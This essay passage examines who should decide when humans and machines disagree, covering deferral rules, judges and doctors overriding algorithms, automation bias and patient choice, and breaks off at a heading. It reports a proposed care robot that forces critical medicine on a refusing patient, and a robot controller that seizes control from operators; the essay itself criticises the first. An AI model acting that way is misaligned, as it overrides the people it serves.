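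Suppose the machine is in control. Let D be the amount by which future costs would be lower under human control, h the cost of making the human switch her attention, and a the cost of a request by the machine. In a simplified form of the model, the team has three options:

| Option | Expected cost above that of human control |
|---|---|
| The machine carries on | D |
| The human tries to take over unasked | h + (1 − p)D |
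| The machine asks and the human takes over | h + a |

Taking over unasked is better than letting the machine carry on if D is greater than h/p, and better than waiting for a request if D is less than a/(1 − p). Both conditions can hold only if p is greater than h/(h + a). If the penalty for interrupting the human (h) is 0.3 and the penalty for a request (a) is 0.2, this threshold is 0.6. If p is lower, designers should not rely on the human to step in unasked and should consider alerting her.

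Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating p from the human's past behaviour. For each moment in a task, the system takes the earlier runs in which the machine was in control and had not asked for help, and calculates the share in which the human took over anyway. It can also update the estimate during a run by giving recent behaviour more weight.

They tested the switching rule on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, which had three seconds to descend to a target altitude. Over 1,000 runs, the average costs were:

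| Who was in control | Cost |
|---|---|
| Flip-Team's switching rule | 40.5 |
| The human throughout | 43.2 |
| The machine throughout | 45.6 |
| The human whenever the error passed a fixed limit, otherwise the machine | 55.3 |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than the human's and 11% lower than the machine's. The paper's conclusion reports reductions of 35% and 47%, which these figures contradict. The fixed limit, which called in the human whenever things went badly, did worse than never switching because it did not account for the cost of switching or the chance that the human would not respond.

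The "human" in the test was a second control program. Banik and Hovakimyan fixed its override propensity in advance and gave it to the system, so the test did not show whether the estimate works. More basically, the estimate measures how often a person overrides the machine, not how often she is right to. An operator who grabs the controls at every wobble has a high p. The model also assumes it is known whether her control would be better at a given moment, which in practice is the hardest thing to find out.

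*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) shows what can happen when software misjudges who is performing better. Thirteen people steered a simulated robot through a disaster site with two different controllers. The older controller compared the robot's movement with a route planner's and switched control to the other party when the gap was large. If an operator left the direct route to explore, the software could mistake this for poor driving and take over, and the operator would then take control back. Experimenters counted nearly ten such conflicts per run.

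The older software had judged the operator's competence by how well she followed the planned route, which was not what she was trying to do. The newer controller used a webcam to estimate whether she was watching the screen, and inferred from the robot's path whether she was exploring. Conflicts fell to fewer than five per run, and collisions fell from an average of 1.23 to 0.23. The paper gives a p-value of 0.23 for the collisions, which would not be significant, but this is probably a misprint, since the test statistic corresponds to 0.023.

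### Early experiments on who should hold authority

Two experiments with real people compared ways of dividing authority in a human-robot team. In 2015, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, asked 24 people to assemble a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant. Someone had to decide who would fetch and who would build each of eight kits of parts. Each participant worked under three arrangements, in varying order. The average times in seconds were:

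| Who assigned the tasks | Time to plan | Time to assemble |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 | 582 |
| The participant chose her own tasks, the robot assigned the rest | 108 | 564 |
| The robot | 30 | 520 |

Participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, although the researchers had expected them to prefer the middle arrangement. When participants chose their own tasks, they gave themselves about 12% more work than the robot would have. One participant who preferred to plan by hand found something "soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers".

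This is good evidence for leaving a scheduling problem to a scheduling program. The program had data on how long each person took for each task, so the participants had little useful knowledge to add. They were also students and young professionals in a single 90-minute session, and, as Gombolay and colleagues point out, a robot did not threaten their jobs. Factory workers might feel differently after a year.

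In *A study measuring the impact of shared decision making*, Azhar and Sklar (2016) had 60 people, most of them undergraduates, play a treasure hunt in which a robot searched rooms that the players could not see. Twenty-seven people worked with physical robots and 33 with simulated ones. Each side had something to contribute, since the robot was good at planning routes and the humans at recognizing objects in its photographs. Each person played once as a supervisor, whose commands the robot obeyed, and once as a collaborator. As collaborators, the human and the robot each made a plan, and if the plans differed, the robot argued for its own and gave reasons when asked.

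Teams took longer to decide when they collaborated, but they then finished faster, covered less distance and scored higher. All four differences were statistically significant, and participants trusted the collaborating robot more. But if the human still disagreed after hearing the robot's reasons, the robot followed her plan. The experiment therefore supports exchanging information before a decision, and is compatible with a human always making the final decision. Some of the benefit may have come from the robot's route planner, since supervisors had to choose the order of the rooms without it.

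Azhar and Sklar cite the Lego experiment as support for sharing decisions, although the robot in that experiment did best when it assigned everything itself. The results differ mainly because the tasks do. Consulting a human is worthwhile when each side knows something the other doesn't, but it takes time and adds little when the machine already has all the relevant information.

### Judges and officials who depart from risk scores

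Neither experiment measured how often people are right when they override a machine. Some of the best evidence on this comes from courts. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw a computer-generated risk score before deciding whether to release an arrested person. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, found that seeing the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail. Following the score alone would generally have been less accurate than the judge's decisions, whether or not the judge had seen the score.

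The earlier *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) was much less favorable to judges. It examined bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed it. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to dramatic details.

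The studies differ in their algorithms, courts and methods, so they don't contradict each other outright. Both also have to estimate what detained people would have done if released, because a court can only see whether the people it released commit an offence. If Angelova and colleagues are right, a rule that lets every judge override the algorithm lowers accuracy, and so does a rule that lets none of them. A deferral rule would let only the judges who override well do so, but a court would first have to identify them from their records.

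People can also catch a machine's malfunctions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault made a child-protection system show staff some incorrect risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had the details of each report and could tell that a score did not fit.

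### Doctors and machine advice

Hospital software warns doctors about risky prescriptions. In *Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alert Overrides in Inpatients*, Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2018) found that doctors overrode 73% of alerts of common types. Reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate, but the share varied greatly by type of warning. Overrides of warnings about duplicate drugs were nearly always appropriate, while overrides of warnings about poor kidney function hardly ever were.

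A rate of 60% partly reflects the quality of the alerts, so being right more than half the time doesn't by itself show good judgment. If nine alerts in ten are unnecessary, a doctor who dismisses them all without reading them is right 90% of the time. To find out whether doctors add anything, one has to compare their choices with dismissing every alert of that type. The reviewers' figures suggest that hospitals could switch off many duplicate-drug warnings and make the kidney warnings harder to dismiss.

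Doctors often fail to benefit from diagnostic software even when its advice is better than their own judgment. In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could consult the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, although written cases favour software because someone has already examined the patient and selected the facts.

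This pattern extends beyond medicine. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, humans with AI did better than humans alone, but modestly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to gain when the human was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. This may be because people who are better at a task are also better at noticing when advice about it is wrong. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so their AI systems were much weaker than current ones. If the pattern still holds, better AI will make human overrides more harmful on average, unless people learn to override more selectively.

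### Accepting bad advice and dismissing good advice

A person who sees a machine's advice can go wrong by accepting it when it is mistaken, which is automation bias, or by rejecting it when it is correct. In the invented example, suppose the doctor first forms her own view and then sees the software's. They disagree about 22 scans in 100. Her final accuracy depends on how often she gives way when the software is right and how often she gives way when it is wrong:

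| How the doctor responds | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives way | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| Gives way at random half the time | 50% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Always gives way | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Shows some discernment | 90% | 50% | 92.9% |
| Shows perfect discernment | 100% | 0% | 98.5% |

Urging her to trust the software more, or less, only moves her among the first three rows. To do better than the software, she has to follow its advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

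Recent evidence suggests that even doctors who have taken a course on using AI find this difficult. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 such doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with a language model's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who saw only the original advice. The study shows that bad advice can worsen doctors' diagnoses, but not whether the advice does more good than harm overall, because real software would rarely be wrong half the time.

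Experience gives some protection against wrong advice from a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at all levels of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

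Other radiologists have made the opposite error. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists AI predictions that were more accurate than most of their own. On average, the predictions did not improve their diagnoses, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated each prediction as independent of their own view, although both came from the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless such errors can be corrected, a hospital should usually follow a deferral rule, assigning each case to either a human or the AI, and seldom to a human with AI assistance.

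### Who is more reliable in this case?

Overall accuracy is fairly easy to measure, but applying a deferral rule requires knowing who is more likely to be right about the case at hand. That depends on which past cases one counts as similar. A doctor might do worse than the software on scans in general, better on scans of young women, but worse on scans of young women from one particular machine. Each narrower group is more relevant to the patient but contains fewer past cases to learn from.

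*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) cites earlier findings that simple rules based on a model's confidence can fail when the human is a specialist or when conditions differ from those in training. For example, a program may be confident about a rare disease because it was trained on few examples, while a specialist has seen hundreds.

The human's private knowledge is a deeper problem. She is worth consulting largely because she has information that the software lacks, but the software has to assign the cases without that information. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software is right about 90% of a certain kind of case. A doctor is right 99% of the time if she knows the patient and 70% if she doesn't, and she knows half of these patients. Her average is 84.5%, so if the software has no data on which patients she knows, it will keep every case and get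 90% right. With that data, it would pass her the patients she knows, and together they would get 94.5% right.

Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this kind of loss is generally unavoidable if the human's extra information affects which party is better. They also find that as the human's expertise becomes finer, the software needs a more detailed picture of when she is right. A detailed enough picture would contain much of what she knows, so there might be no need to ask her.

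One remedy is to let the human start the override, since the doctor knows which patients she has met. This is a good argument for allowing overrides even when the machine is more accurate on average. But the remedy helps only if she overrides the machine mainly when she has real knowledge, and most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied were apparently not that selective.

Another remedy is to combine the two opinions instead of choosing between them. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the human and the machine each have half of the relevant information. Any rule for choosing between them is right only half the time, while a program that uses both halves does better. Similarly, if a nurse has only the patient's blood type and a computer has only the donor's, neither has enough information to determine whether the types match, so choosing more carefully between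 their answers would not help.

When the errors are independent, combining opinions is simple arithmetic. If the software is 90% sure that a scan shows illness and a doctor who is right 85% of the time calls it healthy, the weights are 0.90 × 0.15 for "ill" and 0.10 × 0.85 for "healthy". The chance of illness is then 61%. If the software is only 70% sure, the same calculation gives a 71% chance that the scan is healthy, as the doctor said.

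In practice, human and machine errors are often not independent, because both parties may find the same image confusing. In tests with images that 145 people had classified, Nalisnick and colleagues found that the software with the most accurate confidence levels never produced the best combined results. Combining opinions also saves no work, because a human must look at every case.

### Reliability that changes

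Even a correct comparison goes out of date. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. A rule based on their average would be wrong for part of the day. The radiologists may not have become worse overall, though, since one who flags more scans will raise more false alarms but may also find more cancers.

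Mou and colleagues therefore make the deferral rule depend on time. Their software tracks whether the human's recent answers were right and uses this record to decide whether to hand over the next case. In the invented example, the software gets 70% of unusual scans right, so if the doctor's accuracy on them fell from 85% to 65% during a long shift, the software should start deciding them itself. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, this method did better than rules that ignored time. The experts were simulated, although for the photographs their changes in accuracy followed those of real people.

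The method also shows how hard it is to keep such a record. The software learns whether the human was right only in cases that it passes to her and that someone later checks. If it stops passing her cases because she seems tired, it gets no new evidence that she has recovered. Designers could avoid this by still sending her a few randomly chosen cases.

Working with a machine can change how well people perform without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to detect growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused the fall.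 But if the effect is real, a rule of deferring to the machine could be self-fulfilling, because the human would get less practice at the cases it takes away from her and could become worse at them.

### Records that would settle the question

A hospital or court that wants to know whether the human or the machine should decide when they disagree needs records that few now keep. It should record the human's answer before showing her the machine's, because otherwise automation bias will hide disagreements. It should also check the correct answer in every case or a random sample, including cases where neither the human nor the machine flagged anything. Some decisions, such as detaining a defendant, prevent anyone from learning what would have happened otherwise. For some disagreements of this kind, the institution could choose at random whose answer to follow, which is easiest to justify when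 the evidence does not yet favour either side.

The number of cases needed is large but often manageable. In the invented example, the software is right in 61% of disagreements. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split at the usual level of significance, the clinic needs about 150 disagreements, which means nearly 700 scans. For a type of scan that makes up 5% of the total, it needs about 14,000 scans in total. It would have to repeat the test for each doctor it wanted to treat separately, and after a major update to the software. Updates matter because people learn when to trust a particular system. Nalisnick and colleagues cite an experiment in which a team did worse after its AI had improved.

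Cancer screening, lending and content moderation produce enough cases to show who is more often right, so a deferral rule in those fields can be based on evidence. In-flight emergencies are too rare for this. No airline will see 150 disagreements between its pilots and its software about the same kind of engine failure, so airlines have to rely on simulators. A simulator can leave out the conditions that matter, as Boeing's did in its tests of MCAS.

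## The view that the patient should choose

A hospital may establish that its software reads a certain kind of scan better than its doctors do, but this does not tell it what a particular patient wants done about the result. Two people with the same tumour and the same prognosis can reasonably make different choices about surgery. When a doctor and a machine recommend different things, one might therefore leave the choice to the patient, who is the affected person. The argument runs as follows:

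1. The patient bears the result of the decision.
2. A competent patient may choose among medically acceptable options.
3. When a doctor and a machine disagree and neither has erred, both recommendations are medically acceptable.
4. The choice between them therefore belongs to the patient.

### Bearing the result

The result affects the patient far more than her family or doctor, because she will have the pain, the scar or the untreated disease. Her family may have to look after her, and the doctor may be sued if things go badly.

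A patient's stake in the outcome is still not enough to give her the decision. Airline passengers have their lives at stake too, but hardly anyone thinks they should choose whether the captain or the autopilot lands the plane. They all want to land safely, and both the captain and the autopilot are better equipped to determine how. A patient has a stronger claim because what counts as a good result depends partly on what she cares about, which she usually knows better than anyone else. Her claim is much weaker on a question of fact, such as whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour.

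### Options that a doctor will offer

Most doctors now accept that a competent patient may choose among acceptable options. Shared decision making is based on this idea. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* describes it as a process in which a patient and a health professional compare reasonable options and agree on a plan that reflects the patient's informed preferences. According to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, the clinician explains the illness and the risks and benefits of each option, and the patient explains her values and goals.

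A patient's right to choose a treatment is narrower than her right to refuse one. She may turn down any treatment, however sensible, but she can't make a surgeon perform an operation that he thinks will harm her. So when a doctor and an advisory system disagree, the doctor can act at once if she sides with him, but if she sides with the system, she still needs a doctor who is willing to do what it recommends.

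### Errors that nobody has found

The weakest premise is that both recommendations are acceptable when neither side has erred. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma describe a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from a severe heart condition or a less urgent stomach problem. The doctor suspects a stomach problem and recommends an outpatient appointment. The hospital's software gives a high probability of a cardiac event and recommends immediate admission. Pozzi and Jongsma reject the assumption that one side must be right and the other wrong, because medical decisions also involve values, uncertainty and practical limits such as the number of free beds.

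This view is convincing for the decision to admit the patient, which depends on how much risk is tolerable, but less so for the diagnosis, because the patient either has a serious heart condition or does not. A patient who has one and chooses to go home may die.

"Neither has erred" may mean only that both sides assessed the evidence competently, and competent assessments can still contradict each other. In the imaginary clinic that sorts scans into "healthy" and "ill", one side is wrong whenever they disagree, and patients who picked a side at random would do worse than if they had always followed the software.

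A patient may also be unable to notice the error. Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, repeat reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, often gave unsafe advice because it was trained on data from too few patients, who were also invented. A patient choosing between her oncologist's advice and Watson's could have picked a dangerous treatment, believing both options were sound.

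The argument therefore holds only if someone confirms, before the patient chooses, that both sides used the right records and images. A competent doctor who has seen the evidence must also be willing to defend each recommendation as reasonable. These checks will not catch every error, but patients already run that risk when they choose between two doctors' opinions.

A second opinion can be part of the check. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2022) argue that patients should have a right to one when AI has supported their diagnosis or treatment plan, and that it need not come from a physician. It should at least come from a source unlikely to share the original error, since a second program that learned from the same images might repeat it.

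The premise is much easier to defend when the doctor and the machine agree on the facts but weigh them differently. *Owning Decisions*, a paper on decision-support software, points out that a system can get every fact right and still promote values its user does not hold. In such a disagreement, the patient's priorities should replace both the doctor's and the machine's.

### Software that adapts to the patient's values

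In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) argues for "value-flexible" systems, which take account of each patient's goals when they recommend treatments. Her example of a system without this flexibility is Watson, which, according to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, ranked treatments by how much they lengthened life and ignored its quality. She warns that if designers build in fixed value judgements that nobody can see, medicine could return to paternalism, with the computer in place of the doctor. But she thinks a well-designed system could help doctors and patients decide together.

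Watson only gave advice, which doctors and patients were free to reject, but people can reject a value judgement only if they notice it. A patient who sees a treatment at the top of a list may well assume it is the best one for her, when it is only the one most likely to keep her alive longest.

The ethicist Kathleen Creel and her colleagues apply the same idea to diagnosis. Software that reads scans typically calculates the probability of a disease, and someone has to decide how high that probability must be before the patient has further tests or treatment. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes three ways to set this threshold:

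- The programmers fix it for everyone, and the doctor sees only the resulting recommendation.
- The software adjusts it to the patient's attitude to risk, without using the doctor's judgement.
- The software tells the doctor the probability, and the doctor applies a threshold that suits the patient.

Creel and her colleagues recommend letting the doctor apply the threshold, because this uses both the patient's values and the doctor's knowledge. Patients in focus groups at two universities also rejected the arrangements that left the doctor out. Creel and her colleagues propose a short questionnaire before the examination to learn the patient's values. It might ask whether she would rather risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumour than risk missing a cancer.

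The calculation behind such a threshold is simple. Let M be how bad the patient thinks it would be to miss the disease, U how bad an unnecessary procedure would be, and p the probability of disease. Going ahead with the procedure is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)U, which means when:

p > U / (U + M)

For a patient who thinks a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, the threshold is 10%. Stanford HAI mentions a threshold of 90% for a patient who dislikes treatment, presumably as an illustration, since it would suit only someone who thought an unnecessary procedure was nine times as bad as a missed cancer.

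Now suppose that a doctor puts the chance of cancer at 5% and the software puts it at 15%. With invented values for three patients, the results are:

| How much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary procedure | Patient's threshold | If the doctor's 5% is right | If the software's 15% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 times | 2% | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| 9 times | 10% | Wait | Go ahead |
| 3 times | 25% | Wait | Wait |

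The disagreement matters only to the patient whose threshold is between the two estimates. The other two patients can decide without working out which estimate to believe.

A questionnaire can still misrepresent what someone wants. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* discusses a patient called Alice, who prefers a longer life to comfort, so her doctor favours chemotherapy. But she wants the extra time to see her granddaughter born. If chemotherapy will not keep her alive until then, she may prefer palliative care, which aims at comfort. A form that recorded only "longer life" could then lead to the wrong treatment. Her doctor has to ask again once he knows how much time chemotherapy is likely to give her.

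### Three powers a patient might have

Letting the patient choose can mean giving her any of three powers, and she may want one without the others.

| Power | When she uses it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| To choose between two recommendations | After the doctor and the machine have disagreed | Time, and someone to tell her about the disagreement |
| To choose in advance whose judgement will prevail | Before the examination or treatment | A fair idea of how reliable each of them is |
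| To refuse the machine altogether | Before anyone uses it on her case | A doctor who can work without it |

A patient can choose between two recommendations only if she knows that there are two, so a doctor who doesn't tell her has in effect made the choice himself. Pozzi and Jongsma leave open whether doctors should tell patients. They note that patients probably trust experts more when the experts agree, but also that medicine is unavoidably uncertain and patients have a right to take an active part in decisions.

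A patient who chooses in advance writes a deferral rule for her own care. She may need different rules for different decisions. *How Much Decision Power Should (A)I Have?* (Kim, Vegt and colleagues, 2024) found that how much people wanted to leave to software varied with the person and the situation. The researchers took 27 women with recent experience of pregnancy through an interactive story whose heroine is at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition with high blood pressure. The women could use a calculator that worked out the effects of their own plans, an adviser that recommended options, or a "virtual doctor" that, once switched on, decided for them unless they stopped it.

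Eleven women chose the calculator and nine chose the adviser for the dose of a calcium supplement. Sixteen chose the adviser for the date of an early delivery, which might save the mother but endanger the baby. Six were willing to use the software without a health professional for the calcium decision, but nobody wanted to for the delivery. The sample was small, and the women never saw the software fail because the story ended well whatever they chose.

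Refusing the machine altogether requires less judgement from the patient, because she does not have to compare two recommendations. Ploug and Holm defended a right to refuse in 2020, arguing that doctors help patients work out what they want, that AI systems can be biased and hard to understand, and that a patient may reasonably worry about what AI will do to society. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020), a reply to them, accepts the right but objects to basing it on whether the patient's concerns are rational, because someone would then have to judge her ideology or religion.

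The right to refuse AI is also separate from the right to contest its results. Holm's lecture slides (2024) list separate rights to know that AI was involved, to contest it effectively, to get a second opinion and to receive care from humans only. The Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination* describes a later commentary in which Holm and several colleagues also call for patients to be able to request an explanation and withdraw consent.

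Human-only care could become hard to provide. A hospital would need doctors who work well without the software, and the Polish colonoscopy study suggests that doctors may lose that skill as they get used to the software. A patient who refuses the software may then get worse care than patients got before it existed.

### What patients and students say they want

In surveys, people strongly support doctors, but researchers rarely ask them whether the patient should choose. For *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow* (2021), Lennartz, Dratsch and colleagues asked patients waiting for scans at a hospital in Cologne whose diagnosis to follow if a physician and an AI disagreed. Of the 229 patients who completed the questionnaire, 66.8% chose the physician, 2.6% chose the AI, 24.5% were undecided and the rest gave no answer. "The patient should choose"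 was not an option, so the study can't show how many would have preferred it.

The patients rated AI above physicians at basing treatment plans on the latest research, but they found it less acceptable for more serious diseases. Fewer than half of the people who received the questionnaire completed it, and most of those who did had a history of cancer. The survey dates from early 2020, before most people had used a chatbot.

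Of the 159 patients who picked a side on the diagnosis, 153 chose the physician. If patients at the imaginary clinic chose in the same proportions whenever the doctor and the software disagreed, the clinic would get 85.2% of scans right. Always following the doctor would give nearly the same result, 85%.

*German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* (McLennan, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) reports an October 2019 survey of 844 new medical students in Munich. The students rated three statements about what should happen when a physician and a well-tested, accurate algorithm disagree about treatment. Among those who answered, 82.5% agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail, 30.5% that the patient should choose and 8.4% that the algorithm should prevail.

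The students rated each statement separately, so they could agree with more than one. At least a tenth must have agreed both that the physician should prevail and that the patient should choose. Perhaps these students thought that a patient should be free to choose but ought to follow her doctor. Opinions also varied much more on the patient's choice than on the other two statements. The students had only just begun their course, so their answers reflect what future doctors believed before any training.

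Patients in focus groups also had mixed views. For *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Richardson, Smith and colleagues (2021) spoke to 87 American patients in 15 groups. Participants wanted to be able to opt out of AI and dispute its recommendations, but they also commonly expected doctors to have the final say over treatment plans. None reported experience of AI in their own care, and 93% were white, so other patients may have different views.

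People may behave differently when they face a specific risk. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which 1,606 American adults imagined they had been scanned for lung cancer. Each read one of four sets of results, rated their agreement with the radiologist from 1 to 6, and chose between another scan in six months and immediate further tests.

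| Recommendations | Average agreement with the radiologist | Chose what the radiologist recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist: wait. No AI | 4.57 | 63% |
| Radiologist: wait. AI: wait | 4.55 | 63% |
| Radiologist: test now. AI: wait | 4.63 | 64% |
| Radiologist: wait. AI: test now | 4.01 | 48% |

When the radiologist advised waiting and no AI was involved, 37% of participants still wanted tests at once. An AI recommendation to test at once raised this to 52%. Many participants preferred to be tested and did not necessarily trust the AI more than the radiologist, since most followed the radiologist when only the AI recommended waiting. People who generally want doctors to do everything possible were especially likely to disagree with a radiologist who advised less testing than the AI.

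Participants in the experiment chose the test but were not asked who should have the final say, and nobody's health was at stake. The results do suggest that showing patients both recommendations lowers their opinion of a radiologist who recommends less testing than the AI. Participants rated such a radiologist 6.8 out of 10 as a doctor, compared with 7.5 for one who gave the same advice without AI. Radiologists who know this may order unnecessary tests to protect their reputations, and the patient would then no longer hear their honest opinion.

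In the largest of these studies, *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) showed 3,000 American adults pairs of imaginary visits to have a rash diagnosed and asked which visit they would prefer. People were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. They were 32 points more likely to choose one if the AI performed better than a specialist rather than worse than a general practitioner, and 11 points more likely if the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the AI.

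People therefore care about accuracy as well as having a human present, which suggests they could use performance records sensibly if they had to choose in advance whose judgement should prevail. But every visit involved AI, so participants could not refuse it, and Bracic and colleagues did not ask what should happen if the clinician and the AI disagreed.

### When the patient disagrees with the robot

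A patient may also disagree with the machine itself, with no doctor in the room. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, imagine a care robot that brings someone her medicine at home. She refuses it, and the robot has to either respect her refusal or press the medicine on her to prevent harm. Their example rules make the answer depend on the medicine:

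| Medicine | Example | What the robot does if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Critical and urgent | An asthma inhaler | Gives it anyway and calls for support at once |
| Critical but less urgent | An antibiotic | Holds off for two hours, then gives it and calls for support |
| Not critical | A vitamin | Does not give it, counts her refusals and calls for support at the tenth in a row |

Townsend and colleagues say that people such as doctors, carers and patients should make the moral choices and the robot should only carry them out. They have not yet consulted any of these people, and they do not claim that their example rules are morally right. The rules show how to write a general instruction with exceptions, in the form "when A, then B, unless C".

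Even this small set of rules contains mistakes in its formal version, the one a computer would follow. In the written rules, the robot waits two hours if a critical medicine has moderate or low urgency, but in the formal version it waits only if the urgency is low. A robot running the formal version would therefore, within a minute, press the patient to take a medicine of moderate urgency. The formal version also turns the two-hour wait into a deadline, so the robot could act at any time within those two hours.

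A more serious problem is that the rules depend on how much the patient needs the medicine and not on whether she can decide for herself. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* distinguishes soft paternalism, which overrides someone who lacks the capacity or information to judge her own interests, from hard paternalism, which overrides someone who has both. Townsend and colleagues mention that a real robot might have to assess the patient's cognitive state, but their rules leave this out. Their rule for critical medicines is therefore hard paternalism when the patient is competent and informed.

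The patient might refuse her insulin, which Townsend and colleagues also count as critical. She may have noticed that her blood sugar is already low, and the injection could then kill her. Even if she has no such reason, a nurse may not inject a competent adult who refuses, and a robot should have no more power over her body than a nurse. It should tell her what may happen without the medicine, ask why she does not want it and call a person. Nobody can undo an injection, but if the robot is wrong to hold back, that person may still persuade her in time.

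### Patients who cannot decide, and decisions that cannot wait

The argument that the patient should choose assumes a competent patient, so it does not apply directly to people who are unconscious, confused or too young to choose. Someone else has to decide for them, guided where possible by what they said earlier. If the robot's user has severe dementia and no human can reach her in time, the case for letting the robot take over is much stronger, and her situation resembles that of the unconscious F-16 pilot.

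A machine or a doctor might wrongly treat disagreement as a sign of incapacity. If a care robot could conclude from a patient's refusal that she was confused, her refusal would never count. A human should therefore assess her capacity for the particular kind of decision, preferably before any dispute arises. Someone who can't manage her finances may still understand that she does not want a tablet.

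Urgency causes a similar difficulty. A patient in cardiac arrest, unlike the patient with a possible heart condition, has no time to hear both opinions. Choosing in advance helps when the emergency is foreseeable. Pre-eclampsia can worsen too fast for discussion, so Kim and colleagues had the women in their story consider possible delivery dates before any symptoms appeared. In an unforeseen emergency, the medical team has to act first and give the patient any remaining choices afterwards.

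### Harm to others

Suppose a doctor thinks a teacher has infectious tuberculosis and the software classifies her scan as healthy. The teacher may have good reasons to decline treatment, but she should not be able to return to her classroom just because she prefers the software's answer. Her choice would also affect her pupils, so the first premise no longer supports her claim to decide alone. The same is true of a driver who may have epilepsy and chooses the diagnosis that lets him keep driving.

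The view that the patient should choose is harder to apply outside medicine, because a patient can usually choose a treatment without choosing for anyone else. When a driver and her car disagree about a lane change, the outcome also affects the people in the next car, and no one can ask them what they want.

### The burden of judging two experts

The patient usually knows less about medicine than her doctor and less about the software than its makers, so it may seem unfair to ask her whether the doctor or the software is right. Nearly a quarter of the patients in Cologne were undecided even in an imaginary case. A frightened person who has just heard two different diagnoses may find the choice even harder, and may blame herself if it turns out badly.

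It is fairer to ask the patient questions she is better placed to answer, such as how she would feel about an unnecessary operation compared with a missed cancer. As the example with thresholds showed, her answer sometimes decides what to do without showing who is right. Software might help explain the options, but the evidence is still limited. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites a review of 39 publications whose methods differed too much for the reviewers to calculate an overall effect, and concludes that the evidence supports only cautious interest.

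If the patient's threshold falls between the two estimates, her values will not settle the decision, and she should be free to leave it to someone else. Many patients would leave it to their doctor. But the doctor is a party to the dispute, so a patient who is unsure about his judgement has good reason to want someone else to review the case.

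## The view that a third party or an appeal should settle it

A patient who cannot decide between her doctor's opinion and a program's might ask another doctor, who had no part in either, to choose between them. Or she might have a right to challenge one of the opinions and have it reviewed under fixed rules. In both cases a procedure determines whose decision takes effect, so nobody has to decide in advance whether doctors or programs deserve more trust.

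### The case for procedure

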